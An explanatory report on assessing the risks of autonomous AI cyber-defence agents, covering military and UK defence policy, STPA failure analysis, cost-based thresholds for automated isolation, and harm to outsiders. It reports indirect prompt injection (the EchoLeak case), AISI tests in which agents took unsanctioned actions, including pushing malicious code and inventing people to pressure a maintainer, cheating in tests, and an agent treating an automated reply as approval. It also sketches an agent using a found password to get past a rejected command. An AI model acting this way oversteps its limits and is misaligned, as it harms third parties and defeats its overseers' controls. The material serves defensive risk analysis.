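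### Rules for autonomous weapons and for AI

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as well as autonomous systems that are not weapons. An agent that only defends its own network is therefore excluded on both grounds. The directive still covers an autonomous gun on the same network, so a commander should be wary of letting the agent patch the gun's software without the testing that the directive requires for the weapon.

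Ordinary cybersecurity rules fill most of the gap: Instruction 8510.01, the new construct and the authorising official's conditions. Commanders' orders and international law also apply. Together they determine who may approve an agent and what evidence that person needs, but they offer little guidance on when an agent may disconnect a computer that soldiers are using in combat.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) call the policy frameworks for designing and fielding such agents "largely undefined". They work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point but write in their own name. They blame a circle in which organisations put off deploying agents they don't trust, which leaves policymakers without the experience they need to write good rules. Their claim that no organisation has specifically addressed the new problems of autonomous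 AI goes too far, since the five countries' guidance on agents deals with several of them. But that guidance wasn't written for combat, and its restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out the convoy's agent.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to defensive agents because it covers AI across defence, in weapons and elsewhere. It gives project teams duties based on the ministry's five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigating bias and harm, and reliability. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks early and throughout its life. Defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for how they apply these rules, and riskier uses need more senior approval.

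For the convoy's agent, the principle of understanding would require the crew to know what it may isolate and how to undo that isolation. The principle of reliability would require evidence from conditions like those on the road. JSP 936 applies alongside the ministry's existing rules on safety, security and law, so the officer's approval would not be enough to put the agent on a vehicle, and a commander would still have to accept the risk of the mission.

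### Do businesses put availability and cost first?

Norlander writes that most businesses aim for reliability, availability and high technical performance at the lowest possible cost, and that their awareness of risk is often limited. Military systems, he argues, need "extraordinary risk awareness" because failures lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If he is right, a company's experience with defence agents would be a poor guide for an army, and perhaps a warning to other companies.

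Stanton offers no data, only a citation to a 1997 work by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His list of dangerous fields also includes aviation, shipping and nuclear power, where many operators are commercial. His contrast is therefore between high and low hazard, and a private company running a nuclear plant belongs in the same high-hazard group as the army. An organisation that needs to take extraordinary care also may not do so. Stanton admits that the military has put off maintaining its networks for three decades, and the Pentagon faults its own former framework for neglecting operational needs.

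Putting availability first is also weak evidence that an organisation neglects risk. The wholesaler protects its identity server because an outage would stop its orders, and Stanton protects a radio link because an outage could kill a soldier. Both put availability first to try to reduce the risk of false containment. Norlander's description may well fit many firms, but it doesn't show that they would manage an agent worse. The two settings differ more clearly in how much harm an outage can do and whether anyone can be reached in time to reverse it.

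Military risk assessment also requires more attention to outsiders than corporate risk assessment does. The Army classes unacceptable collateral damage as catastrophic, alongside death and mission failure, and tells staff to consider the danger an operation poses to civilians. A company can leave its customers' losses out of its risk register unless a law, a contract or a framework such as the AI RMF leads it to include them.

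| | Enterprise practice | Military practice |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Services, data and income | The mission, and the people and equipment that carry it out |
| Unit of loss | Mostly money and hours of outage; lives in hazardous industries | Mission failure, deaths and injuries, lost equipment |
| Who accepts risk | A senior manager acting as authorising official | An authorising official for the system; for each mission, a commander at the level that command policy sets |
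| Time available | Weeks or months to authorise; often minutes or hours to reach an engineer afterwards | Time for analysis before departure; perhaps seconds during the mission, with no contact with headquarters |
| Treatment of outsiders | Varies; the firm may count only its own losses | Staff assess danger to civilians, and severe collateral damage ranks with mission failure |

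## Finding the ways a defence agent can fail

A risk register and an Army hazard assessment both start from a list of things that could go wrong. The wholesaler found one of these only because an administrator happened to reset several hundred passwords while the agent was in shadow mode. A firm that waits for such events will learn only about the failures that occur during its trial, so it also needs a way to look for others.

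### Five sources of failure and four kinds of harm

In the risk chapter of the AICA book, Ligo and colleagues describe five ways an agent can go wrong. The simplest is a wrong prediction, such as classifying a healthy server as infected. If the agent relies on an opaque model, its developers may be unable to explain the error or prevent the next one.

Biased or corrupted data can cause a defence agent to make mistakes. An agent that learned mostly from daytime office traffic may treat night-shift activity as suspicious, and if a server's clock runs an hour slow, harmless events can appear in an order that suggests an attack. Attackers can also hack or destroy the agent itself, which is an attractive target if it has permission to isolate 300 servers.

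The other two sources matter when several agents work together. Lost or delayed messages can stop them coordinating, and an intruder may alter the messages. A group can also behave in ways that no single agent does. In NATO's vehicle example, agents that receive a warning isolate their systems from one another. If the warning is false, the vehicle can lose its map and radio even though every agent follows its rules correctly. Testing one agent on one computer would not reveal this failure.

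Ligo and colleagues also sort the consequences into four classes:

- **Functional:** The agent needlessly shuts down a service to avert an attack.
- **Safety:** While responding to an attack on an oil refinery, the agent disables critical control systems and causes an explosion that kills people living nearby.
- **Security:** The agent accidentally creates a vulnerability. For example, it might restore a server from a backup that predates an important patch.
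- **Ethical:** The agent treats some people unfairly or protects one group at another's expense. An agent whose training data included few logins from abroad might keep locking out the employees who work there.

Any of the five sources can lead to any of the four consequences, which gives a team twenty combinations to discuss. The list is a decent checklist for a first meeting, but an entry such as "communication failure, functional harm" doesn't identify the action that causes the harm, the circumstances that make it harmful or a way to prevent it.

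### Analysing "isolate host" with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out those details. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts study commands and the information those commands are based on, as well as broken components.

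Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they work out the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons the command might go wrong in those circumstances.

The wholesaler wants to avoid losing orders and having its data stolen or destroyed. These losses could occur if a healthy server that the business needs is offline, or if a compromised server is still connected. In the control structure, the authorising official sets the agent's operating envelope. The agent sends the command "isolate host" to the network controller, which cuts the server's connections. Monitoring software on the servers reports to the agent. Engineers can override the agent.

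The agent chooses its commands using an internal picture of the system it controls, which STPA calls a process model. This picture includes which servers are infected, which are already isolated and what each one is for. Many unsafe commands occur because the picture does not match the real network.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may cause harm by giving it, by not giving it, by giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The table applies these categories to invented cases at the wholesaler.

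| "Isolate host" is harmful when | Case | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it | The agent isolates the stock database during the overnight count, and the warehouse cannot ship orders. | Thousands of rapid changes resemble ransomware, and the agent has no record of planned work. | The agent receives the work schedule. The network controller requires an engineer's approval to isolate a server during scheduled work. |
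| The agent does not give it | An intruder copies customer records from a file server for a week. | The intruder has switched off the monitoring software, and the agent treats the lack of alerts as a sign of health. | A server that stops reporting triggers an alert to the on-call engineer. |
| It comes too early | The agent isolates an infected web server before the spare is running, and the online shop closes. | The agent marks the spare as ready as soon as it has sent the start command. | The network controller checks that the spare is answering customers before it isolates the infected server. |
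| It comes too late | The agent isolates a server after an intruder has stolen credentials from it and moved to another. | The monitoring software sends its reports in ten-minute batches. | Urgent reports go out at once. Each isolation also revokes the credentials recently used on that server. |
| It lasts too long | A repaired server stays offline all weekend and misses its backups. | Engineers record the repair in a system that the agent cannot read. | After two hours, the network controller calls an engineer, who must renew the isolation or end it. |

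In the last three rows, every component works as its designers intended, so a team that only asked how each component might break could easily miss these failures.

The controls also create new hazards. Checking the spare web server first prevents the agent from isolating a server too early, but it may delay isolation long enough for the intruder to move to another machine. An isolation that expired automatically would avoid the lost weekend, but it might reconnect a server that the intruder still controls. The analysts therefore need to go through the table again with the proposed controls in place.

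STPA can only cover what the analysts put in the diagram. If they leave out the company that runs the wholesaler's payroll, none of the cases will involve payroll. The method also produces no probabilities, so the firm can't use it to decide which of these cases to spend the most on.

### Manipulating the agent

An attacker can cause some of these failures on purpose. Suppose someone cannot break into the wholesaler's web servers but can produce activity that looks like a break-in. If the agent responds by isolating the servers, the online shop goes down and the attacker has done the damage without getting in. Account lockouts have a similar weakness, since anyone who enters enough wrong passwords can lock out the real user, but a defence agent may let the attacker take whole servers offline.

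Once an attacker learns what fools the agent, they can repeat it, so the error rate during an attack may be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary harmless cases.

The firm can require evidence from separate sources before the agent acts, such as suspicious traffic and an unexplained change on the server. An outsider would then have to fake both, but the agent would respond more slowly to some real attacks. A limit on isolations per hour would reduce the damage from a successful trick. But an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real intrusion, so the firm should call in an engineer as soon as the agent reaches it.

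Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker places instructions in outside material that the model processes, diverting it from what its user asked for. A defence agent can hardly avoid such material, because logs contain text written by outsiders. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it may ignore an intruder or isolate a healthy server.

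Chhabra and colleagues describe a 2025 case, EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. They also cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences. Injected instructions can spread between agents that trust one another, which weakens the case for having a second agent check the first, at least if both read the same logs.

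Newer models may be harder to fool. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is OpenAI's own comparison of two of its products, and a defence agent may face prompt injections every day from people who can keep trying.

There is little research on containing a deceived agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers published between 2023 and 2025 and found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. About 66% of the papers dealt with what agents take in, including prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses in how agents act, such as misuse of their tools. The damage to the wholesaler happens when the agent acts, so the wholesaler has few published results to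 draw on.

The review left out reinforcement-learning agents. A trained policy that receives only numbers won't follow instructions hidden in a log, but an attacker can still try to influence those numbers.

### New networks and new attackers

An agent can also fail without being tricked, because its network or its opponents differ from those in its training. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, measured this with six reinforcement-learning defenders that they had entered in the second CAGE Challenge, where the best of the six finished second. A perfect score in the challenge is zero, and a defender loses points when an attacker gains access to machines and each time the defender restores a machine to a clean state.

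The researchers then changed the simulated network without retraining the agents. In one test, they swapped the identities and operating systems of two servers. The best agent's total score fell from about −57 to −172. The agents had learned facts about individual machines, because each position in their input always described the same machine. They also used decoys that worked only with a particular operating system, and these stopped working after the swap.

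A milder change, giving the attacker extra routes between the same machines, lowered the best agent's score only to about −71. Wolk and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, since defenders usually know what machines they have but may not know every route between them. They also point to earlier work in which agents performed better on new networks when their input described general conditions, such as the share of machines compromised, instead of named machines.

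Five of the six trained agents did worse against a new attacker, by between 11% and 65%, probably because it took paths they had never seen. The new attacker was less efficient than the one they had trained against and wasted turns attacking machines it already controlled. A simple rule-based defender, which only restored machines, did about 11% better against it.

The trained agents still scored far better than the simple rule in all these tests. A buyer who saw only the percentage drops might wrongly prefer the rule for its stability. The score combines the attacker's gains with a penalty for restoring machines, so the wholesaler would also need to find out whether a drop came from an agent missing more attacks or disrupting more healthy machines.

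Real attackers can now change their methods far more than the simulated one did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a hardened practice network called Zero Energy with no planted route for an attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models ran experiments, built tools and devised new techniques during their runs. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

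An agent that learned only from recorded attacks may not recognise a technique that an attacker invents during the intrusion. AISI did not test this directly. AISI's test network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to incidents, and a configuration error gave the attacking models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security.

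Ordinary changes can also make an agent less reliable. Ligo and colleagues note that systems trained to detect intrusions often become less precise as malware and legitimate software change. The wholesaler could therefore see more false containments after a routine software upgrade, even if no attacker has changed anything.

### Agents acting outside their scope

In all the cases above, the agent uses powers that someone meant it to have. Tests in 2026 showed that language-model agents sometimes go beyond their intended powers. In these tests of cyber capability, researchers gave models offensive tasks, often with safeguards off. None tested a deployed defence agent.

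The most detailed account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

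By these counts, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often a defence agent would go out of scope, because the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-scope actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Still, some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

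Less dramatic violations are more common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on a July AISI study that defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

In September, AISI reported on simulations designed to study attacks like the one in its incident. The models' cyber filters were again off, but the models could not reach live systems. GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article gives no run counts, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge. Astra may also have behaved differently because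 it detected signs of a simulation.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other systems. It had often asked for permission first and received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A defence agent that needs an engineer's approval could make the same mistake with an out-of-office message, so the network controller should accept approval only from the engineer directly.

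An agent can also cross a boundary because someone has described the boundary wrongly. Anthropic reports four incidents in which its Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In STPA's terms, Claude's process model was wrong. The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by telling its agent that a group of servers is for testing after the sales department has started using them for orders.

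The wholesaler's agent would have a defensive goal and, hopefully, working safeguards, so the rates from these tests don't apply to it. But it would still pursue a goal with powerful tools. Suppose it concludes that an intruder controls the identity server, but the network controller rejects the agent's command to isolate that server. A persistent agent might find an administrator's password in a log and use it to shut the server down. An analysis limited to the approved command "isolate host" would miss this, so the analysts also need to list what the agent could do with every credential and connection it can reach.

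## Deciding which actions are worth automating

After listing the ways its agent can fail, a firm still has to decide which response actions to automate. Every agent will make mistakes, so the firm needs to know how many it can accept for each attack the agent stops. A short calculation gives a first estimate. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

### When acting beats doing nothing

Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder controls a file server, and the agent can isolate the server at once. Four quantities determine whether it should:

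- *p* is the probability that the alert is real.
- *L* is the loss if the alert is real and nobody does anything.
- *e* is the share of *L* that immediate isolation prevents.
- *D* is the cost of the disruption. The firm pays it whether or not the alert is real, because the server is offline either way.

If the agent does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it isolates the server, the firm pays *D* for certain. It may also suffer the part of the loss that isolation comes too late to prevent, which adds *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

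*D* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *D* < *peL*, so the agent should act when

*p* > *D* / (*eL*)

With *L* at $2 million, *e* at 0.9 and *D* at $20,000, the threshold is about 1.1%. The agent should isolate the server even if the alert is 98% likely to be false, because a needless isolation costs a ninetieth of what a successful one saves.

*D* depends on the state of the network as well as on the action. Isolating one of four web servers might cost $500 if the other three can serve the customers, which puts the threshold at 0.03%. Isolating the last one might cost $160,000, which raises the threshold to 8.9%. An agent that uses one fixed *D* for all web servers will get at least one of these cases badly wrong. *D* also grows with the time it takes to reconnect a server. An estimate of *D* that leaves out costs to people outside the firm is too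 low.

Lee, Fan and colleagues also weighed costs in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, which studied how to build intrusion detectors that take costs into account. Their chapter *Cost Factors and Metrics* distinguishes damage cost, which corresponds to *L*, from response cost, the cost of acting on an alarm. It also includes operational cost, the cost of the processing itself, which the rule above leaves out. Zadok (2000), one of the co-authors, notes in an online edition that costs in different units are hard to compare without a common measure. For example, a firm can't calculate *D* if it can't agree on what an hour without email is worth.

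### A thousand alerts and ten attacks

The probability *p* can be very low even when a detector is accurate. Suppose a network produces one million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. It produces about 9.9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 0.98% of its alerts are real.

That is below the 1.1% threshold, so acting on every alert is not worthwhile. The firm would lose about $20.2 million a day to disruption to prevent about $17.8 million in losses. If the ten malicious events all belong to one attack, the agent could save at most $1.8 million.

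People looking for something rare often overlook how rare it is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an example: a small network with one million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be false.

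The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. In Axelsson's case, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. In the million-event example, even perfect detection would leave that share just under 1%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 1.9% and pass the test. A buyer comparing two detectors should therefore look at false alarms first, and ask what harmless activity the vendor used to measure them.

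Axelsson also compared published test results with the standard his example required. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those results are from the 1990s and are weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

His standard was strict because a person had to read the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. An agent can keep acting on alerts that would exhaust a person, provided the action causes little enough disruption when an alert is false.

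Another way to raise *p* is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, arguing that acting on every signal is wasteful when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Suppose the agent waits for a second detector that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. About 9.8 real alerts and one false alert would pass both, so *p* would rise from under 1% to about 91%. But if an overnight stock count triggers both detectors, the second alert adds almost no evidence. Waiting also reduces *e*.

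### What a human check is worth

The firm can also ask a person to check the alert before anyone isolates the server. Let *R* be the cost of the review and *f* the share of *L* that isolation can still prevent after the review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes.

The firm then pays *R* for every alert, but pays *D* only for real ones. The expected cost of review is *R* + *p*(*D* + (1 − *f*)*L*). Comparing this with the cost of acting immediately shows that immediate action is cheaper when

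(1 − *p*)*D* − *R* < *p*(*e* − *f*)*L*

The left side is what the review saves by avoiding needless disruption, minus its own cost. The right side is what the delay costs. Suppose *p* is 0.3, *f* is 0.5 and *R* is $100, with the other figures as before. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $20,000 + 0.3 × 0.1 × $2,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Review first | $100 + 0.3 × ($20,000 + 0.5 × $2,000,000) | $306,100 |
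| Do nothing | 0.3 × $2,000,000 | $600,000 |

The $100 fee hardly matters here. Review is expensive because the intruder does so much more damage while the reviewer is reading.

With these figures, reviewing an alert is cheapest when *p* is between about 0.01% and 2.4%. Below that range the firm should ignore the alert, and above it the agent should act. The alerts in the million-event example fall inside the range, at 0.98%. Reviewing one costs about $10,100 on average, against $19,600 for doing nothing and $22,000 for immediate action. Having a reviewer available raises the threshold for immediate action from 1.1% to 2.4%.

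Reviewing all 1,010 alerts may not be possible, though. At ten minutes each, they would take about 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With fewer analysts, alerts would queue and *f* would fall as they waited.

The same formulas give different ranges for other actions. The table below assumes a $100 review throughout.

| Action | *D* | *L* | *e* | *f* | Ignore below | Act without review above |
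|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's session and require a new login | $20 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Isolate a laptop | $400 | $200,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| Isolate a file server during a fast attack | $20,000 | $2 million | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| Isolate the same server during a slow theft of data | $20,000 | $2 million | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.006% | 33% |
| Isolate an identity server | $200,000 | $2 million | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 20% |

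Ending a session is less of a burden than reviewing the alert, so the agent should do it without a review. For the file server, how sure the agent must be to act alone depends heavily on the speed of the attack. When an intruder copies files slowly over a week, little is lost during a short review, so the agent should act alone only if it is fairly sure.

Lohn and colleagues point out that large transfers take time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. They also suggest that a defender could slow the network during an attack so that people can keep up. Under the rule, slowing the network raises *f* and strengthens the case for review, although it also causes disruption. Autonomy is most useful when an attack is fast and the response causes little disruption.

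### Replacing single figures with ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for calculating risk when figures such as the cost of an attack are uncertain. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* describes its use at a Swiss telecoms company, where the security team had found that coloured risk charts left people unsure what "red" or "high" meant.

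In The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, analysts first define a loss scenario by stating who or what causes the loss, which asset it affects and what the owner will observe. The standard covers errors and system failures as well as malicious attacks, so analysts can define a scenario for false containment. They then estimate how often the loss will occur and how much it will cost each time.

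Each estimate has a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The range should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the value is below the minimum and a 5% chance that it is above the maximum. To test a range, an analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls within the range, and the other pays $1,000 if the analyst spins a wheel that has a 90% chance of winning and wins. An analyst who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow and should widen it.

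A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value at random from each range, calculates the year's losses and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely different losses are, so an authorising official might learn that there is a one-in-ten chance of losing more than $1 million. The firm can run the simulation with and without the agent, and compare the bad years as well as the averages.

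The same technique works for the decision rule. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that *L* is between $200,000 and $20 million and that *D* is between $5,000 and $80,000. They model both with log-normal distributions, which allow for a few very large values, and use the original figures as medians. The threshold for acting instead of doing nothing would then fall between about 0.08% and 16% in 90% of simulations. An alert with a 30% chance of being real would exceed the threshold in about 98% of simulations, so more research into costs is unlikely to change that decision. An alert with a 0.98% chance would exceed it in only 47%.

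But counting simulations can mislead, because the rule compares average costs. The large values raise the average *L* to about $5.3 million and the average *D* to about $28,500, which gives a threshold of roughly 0.6%. By that measure, acting on the 0.98% alert is better than doing nothing. The firm's first calculation gave the opposite result because it used the middle of the range as if it were the average.

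The Open Group's method also measures loss from the asset owner's point of view. It counts customers' reactions, such as lawsuits, as losses to the firm but leaves out the customers' own losses. An analyst who wants *D* to include those has to add them.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires *p* to be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts a detector scores at 30% turn out to be real. Many detectors are trained on data with a much higher proportion of attacks than a real network has. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events scores an event at 90%. On a network where ten events in a million are malicious, the true probability is about 0.009%. An agent that used the 90% score would isolate the server, although the true probability is too low to justify a $100 review.

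Calibration matters most near the threshold, where it is also hardest to check. If the firm investigates 100 similar alerts and finds one real attack, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. That range includes both rates at which the firm should review the alert and rates at which the agent should act at once. An error in a high score is often harmless. In this example, an alert scored at 30% still calls for immediate isolation if its true probability is 10%.

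The average *L* also depends heavily on rare, extreme losses. In the ranges above, about 40% of it comes from the worst 5% of cases, those costing more than $20 million. The firm has probably never experienced such a loss, so this part of the estimate is close to guesswork.

*D* can have the same problem. Suppose isolating the server usually costs $20,000, but one time in 1,000 it stops something that nobody knew depended on the server and costs $30 million. The average *D* is then about $50,000, and the threshold rises to 2.8%. A trial with 300 isolations would have a 74% chance of not including the expensive case.

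Even a correct average may be the wrong basis for deciding whether to automate an action. The Open Group distinguishes a firm's capacity for loss, which is how much it can lose and stay solvent, from its tolerance for loss, which is how much its managers are willing to lose. If a $30 million loss would bankrupt a firm, it may reasonably refuse to automate an action that could cause such a loss, even if the action saves money on average.

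An attacker who knows what fools the agent can also exploit the rule. A hundred fake alerts that each score 30% would cause $2 million in disruption, as much as the attack the agent is meant to prevent. The attacker could also spread a real attack over many small steps that each score below the threshold. A *p* measured last year won't reflect either tactic. Axelsson notes that detection rates fell sharply for previously unseen attacks in one major evaluation.

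The Open Group's standard recommends calling a risk "unstable" if it is low only because few people are trying to cause the loss. That label applies to a low error rate from a trial with few attacks. The standard also calls a risk "fragile" if a single control keeps it low, as it would at a firm that dismissed its night shift after buying the agent.

The most serious weakness of an agent that runs on many machines is that its errors may be correlated. Suppose a firm has 5,000 computers and the agent wrongly isolates each one on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about five computers go offline on a typical day, and more than fifteen go offline on fewer than one day in 10,000. If every mistake instead has the same cause, such as a software update that looks like ransomware, the firm could have 999 quiet days and then one on which all 5,000 go offline together.

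Both cases average five wrongful isolations a day, so a measured error rate might not distinguish them. The harm is very different, because employees can borrow a spare laptop when five machines are offline but not when all of them are. Adding up *D* for each machine would greatly underestimate the harm in the second case.

The Open Group's standard assumes that the risk factors in a scenario are independent and identically distributed. An analyst who simulated each of the 5,000 computers separately under that assumption would conclude that a total shutdown was practically impossible. A better simulation would first sample whether a shared cause occurs that day, such as a faulty update or a bad change to the agent's model, and then sample the errors it causes. The firm should also apply the rule to the whole batch of isolations, with a *D* for losing all those machines at once, because the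 hundredth isolation in an hour may add much more disruption than the first without any better evidence to support it.

### The complexity of the action and the impact of an error

Lohn and colleagues propose a simpler approach that needs no probabilities. They suggest setting an agent's level of autonomy by the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. The levels could resemble those for self-driving cars, with testing requirements for each. The right level would also depend on the organisation's tolerance for risk and where it uses the agent.

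The impact of an error corresponds roughly to *D*. The rule has no symbol for complexity, but complexity affects how far a firm can trust the other figures. Engineers can predict fairly well what happens when the agent ends one user's session. If the agent rewrites the firewall settings across a whole network, they may not know what *D* is, and the many possible side effects make an expensive surprise more likely. A firm that doubts its estimates has good reason to restrict complex actions even if the rule supports automating them.

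These two dimensions leave out the benefit of acting. Isolating the file server is equally complex, and a mistake equally harmful, whether the suspected attack is fast or slow. Yet the agent should act alone above 2.4% if the attack is fast and only above 33% if it is slow. Lohn and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their study that speed matters, and say that some situations don't need an autonomous agent because speed is not the limiting factor or existing defences already work.

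They also ask whether an agent should have more autonomy in exceptional circumstances, and suggest that authorisation could vary with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do. The base-rate calculation supports this. If malicious events in the earlier example rose from ten to a hundred a day, the share of alerts that were real would rise from about 1% to 9%, enough to justify isolating the server without review. The firm would need good evidence that attacks had increased, since a faulty update or someone trying to provoke the agent could also cause a jump in alerts.

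A firm could use both approaches, first ruling out automation for actions whose effects are too complex to predict or whose worst error it could not survive. For the remaining actions, it could use the rule to set the probability at which the agent may act without asking. Lohn and colleagues observe that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval, and that companies, rather than policymakers, currently decide how much autonomy an agent gets. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor which threshold the product uses for each action, and which values of *D* and *L* that threshold is based on.

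## Counting harm to people outside the organisation

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the organisation whose decision caused it. In the textbook example, a factory pollutes a river, and its accounts leave out the fish that people downstream can no longer catch. A defence agent creates externalities when it switches off systems that people outside the organisation depend on.

In the refinery explosion that Ligo and colleagues describe, the refinery loses equipment and production, but the explosion also kills neighbours, who may have gained nothing from the agent and never agreed to the risk. If their families sue and win, the refinery pays for some of this harm, which gives it a financial reason to prevent another explosion.

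In another of their examples, the agent has learned to shut down an oil pipeline whenever someone gains unauthorised access, but on a cold day a town may need that pipeline for heating. The owner might lose only a day's transport fees, so the shutdown could look sensible if only the owner's losses are counted. Ligo and colleagues suggest an explicit rule that cancels or reverses such a shutdown. The rule will help only if its writers anticipated the town's need for heating and the agent can find out how cold it is.

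Agents can benefit outsiders too. If an agent stops an infection on the wholesaler's network before it spreads to suppliers, the suppliers gain without paying anything. An owner who leaves out that gain may spend too little on defence or make the agent too cautious.

Some of the owner's savings may also come at other people's expense, because an attacker who fails against a firm with an agent may try a firm without one. If half of the attackers who fail go on to do the same damage elsewhere, society gains only half of what the owner saves. That fraction is invented. The real one would be higher for criminals who want a ransom from anybody than for spies who want one company's designs, because the criminals can easily switch targets and the spies can't.

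### Four security measures that hurt outsiders

There is little public evidence about the harm that autonomous AI defenders cause to people outside the organisation. The closest evidence comes from simpler security measures that went wrong.

In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading between computers through a flaw in Windows. Someone released a second worm, Welchia, which broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers produced so much traffic that it slowed or stopped some of the networks it was apparently meant to help. Welchia selected targets, broke in and changed the machines automatically, but it was a fixed program with no means of checking whether a particular network could handle the traffic.

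Welchia entered computers without their owners' authorisation, and the designers of the NATO agent wanted to avoid this kind of behaviour. Kott allows an agent to copy itself to another computer only under exceptional, specified conditions and within a friendly network whose computers are authorised and cooperating. For that reason he rejects the comparison with a "good virus".

Microsoft had legal permission when it acted against No-IP in 2014. No-IP, run by Vitalwerks, gives customers a fixed internet name, or hostname, for devices whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals were using some of these hostnames to control malware, and on 30 June Microsoft obtained an American court order to take over 23 of No-IP's domains. iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure* reports that, according to No-IP, Microsoft meant to block only the bad hostnames, but Microsoft's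 systems could not handle the billions of queries.

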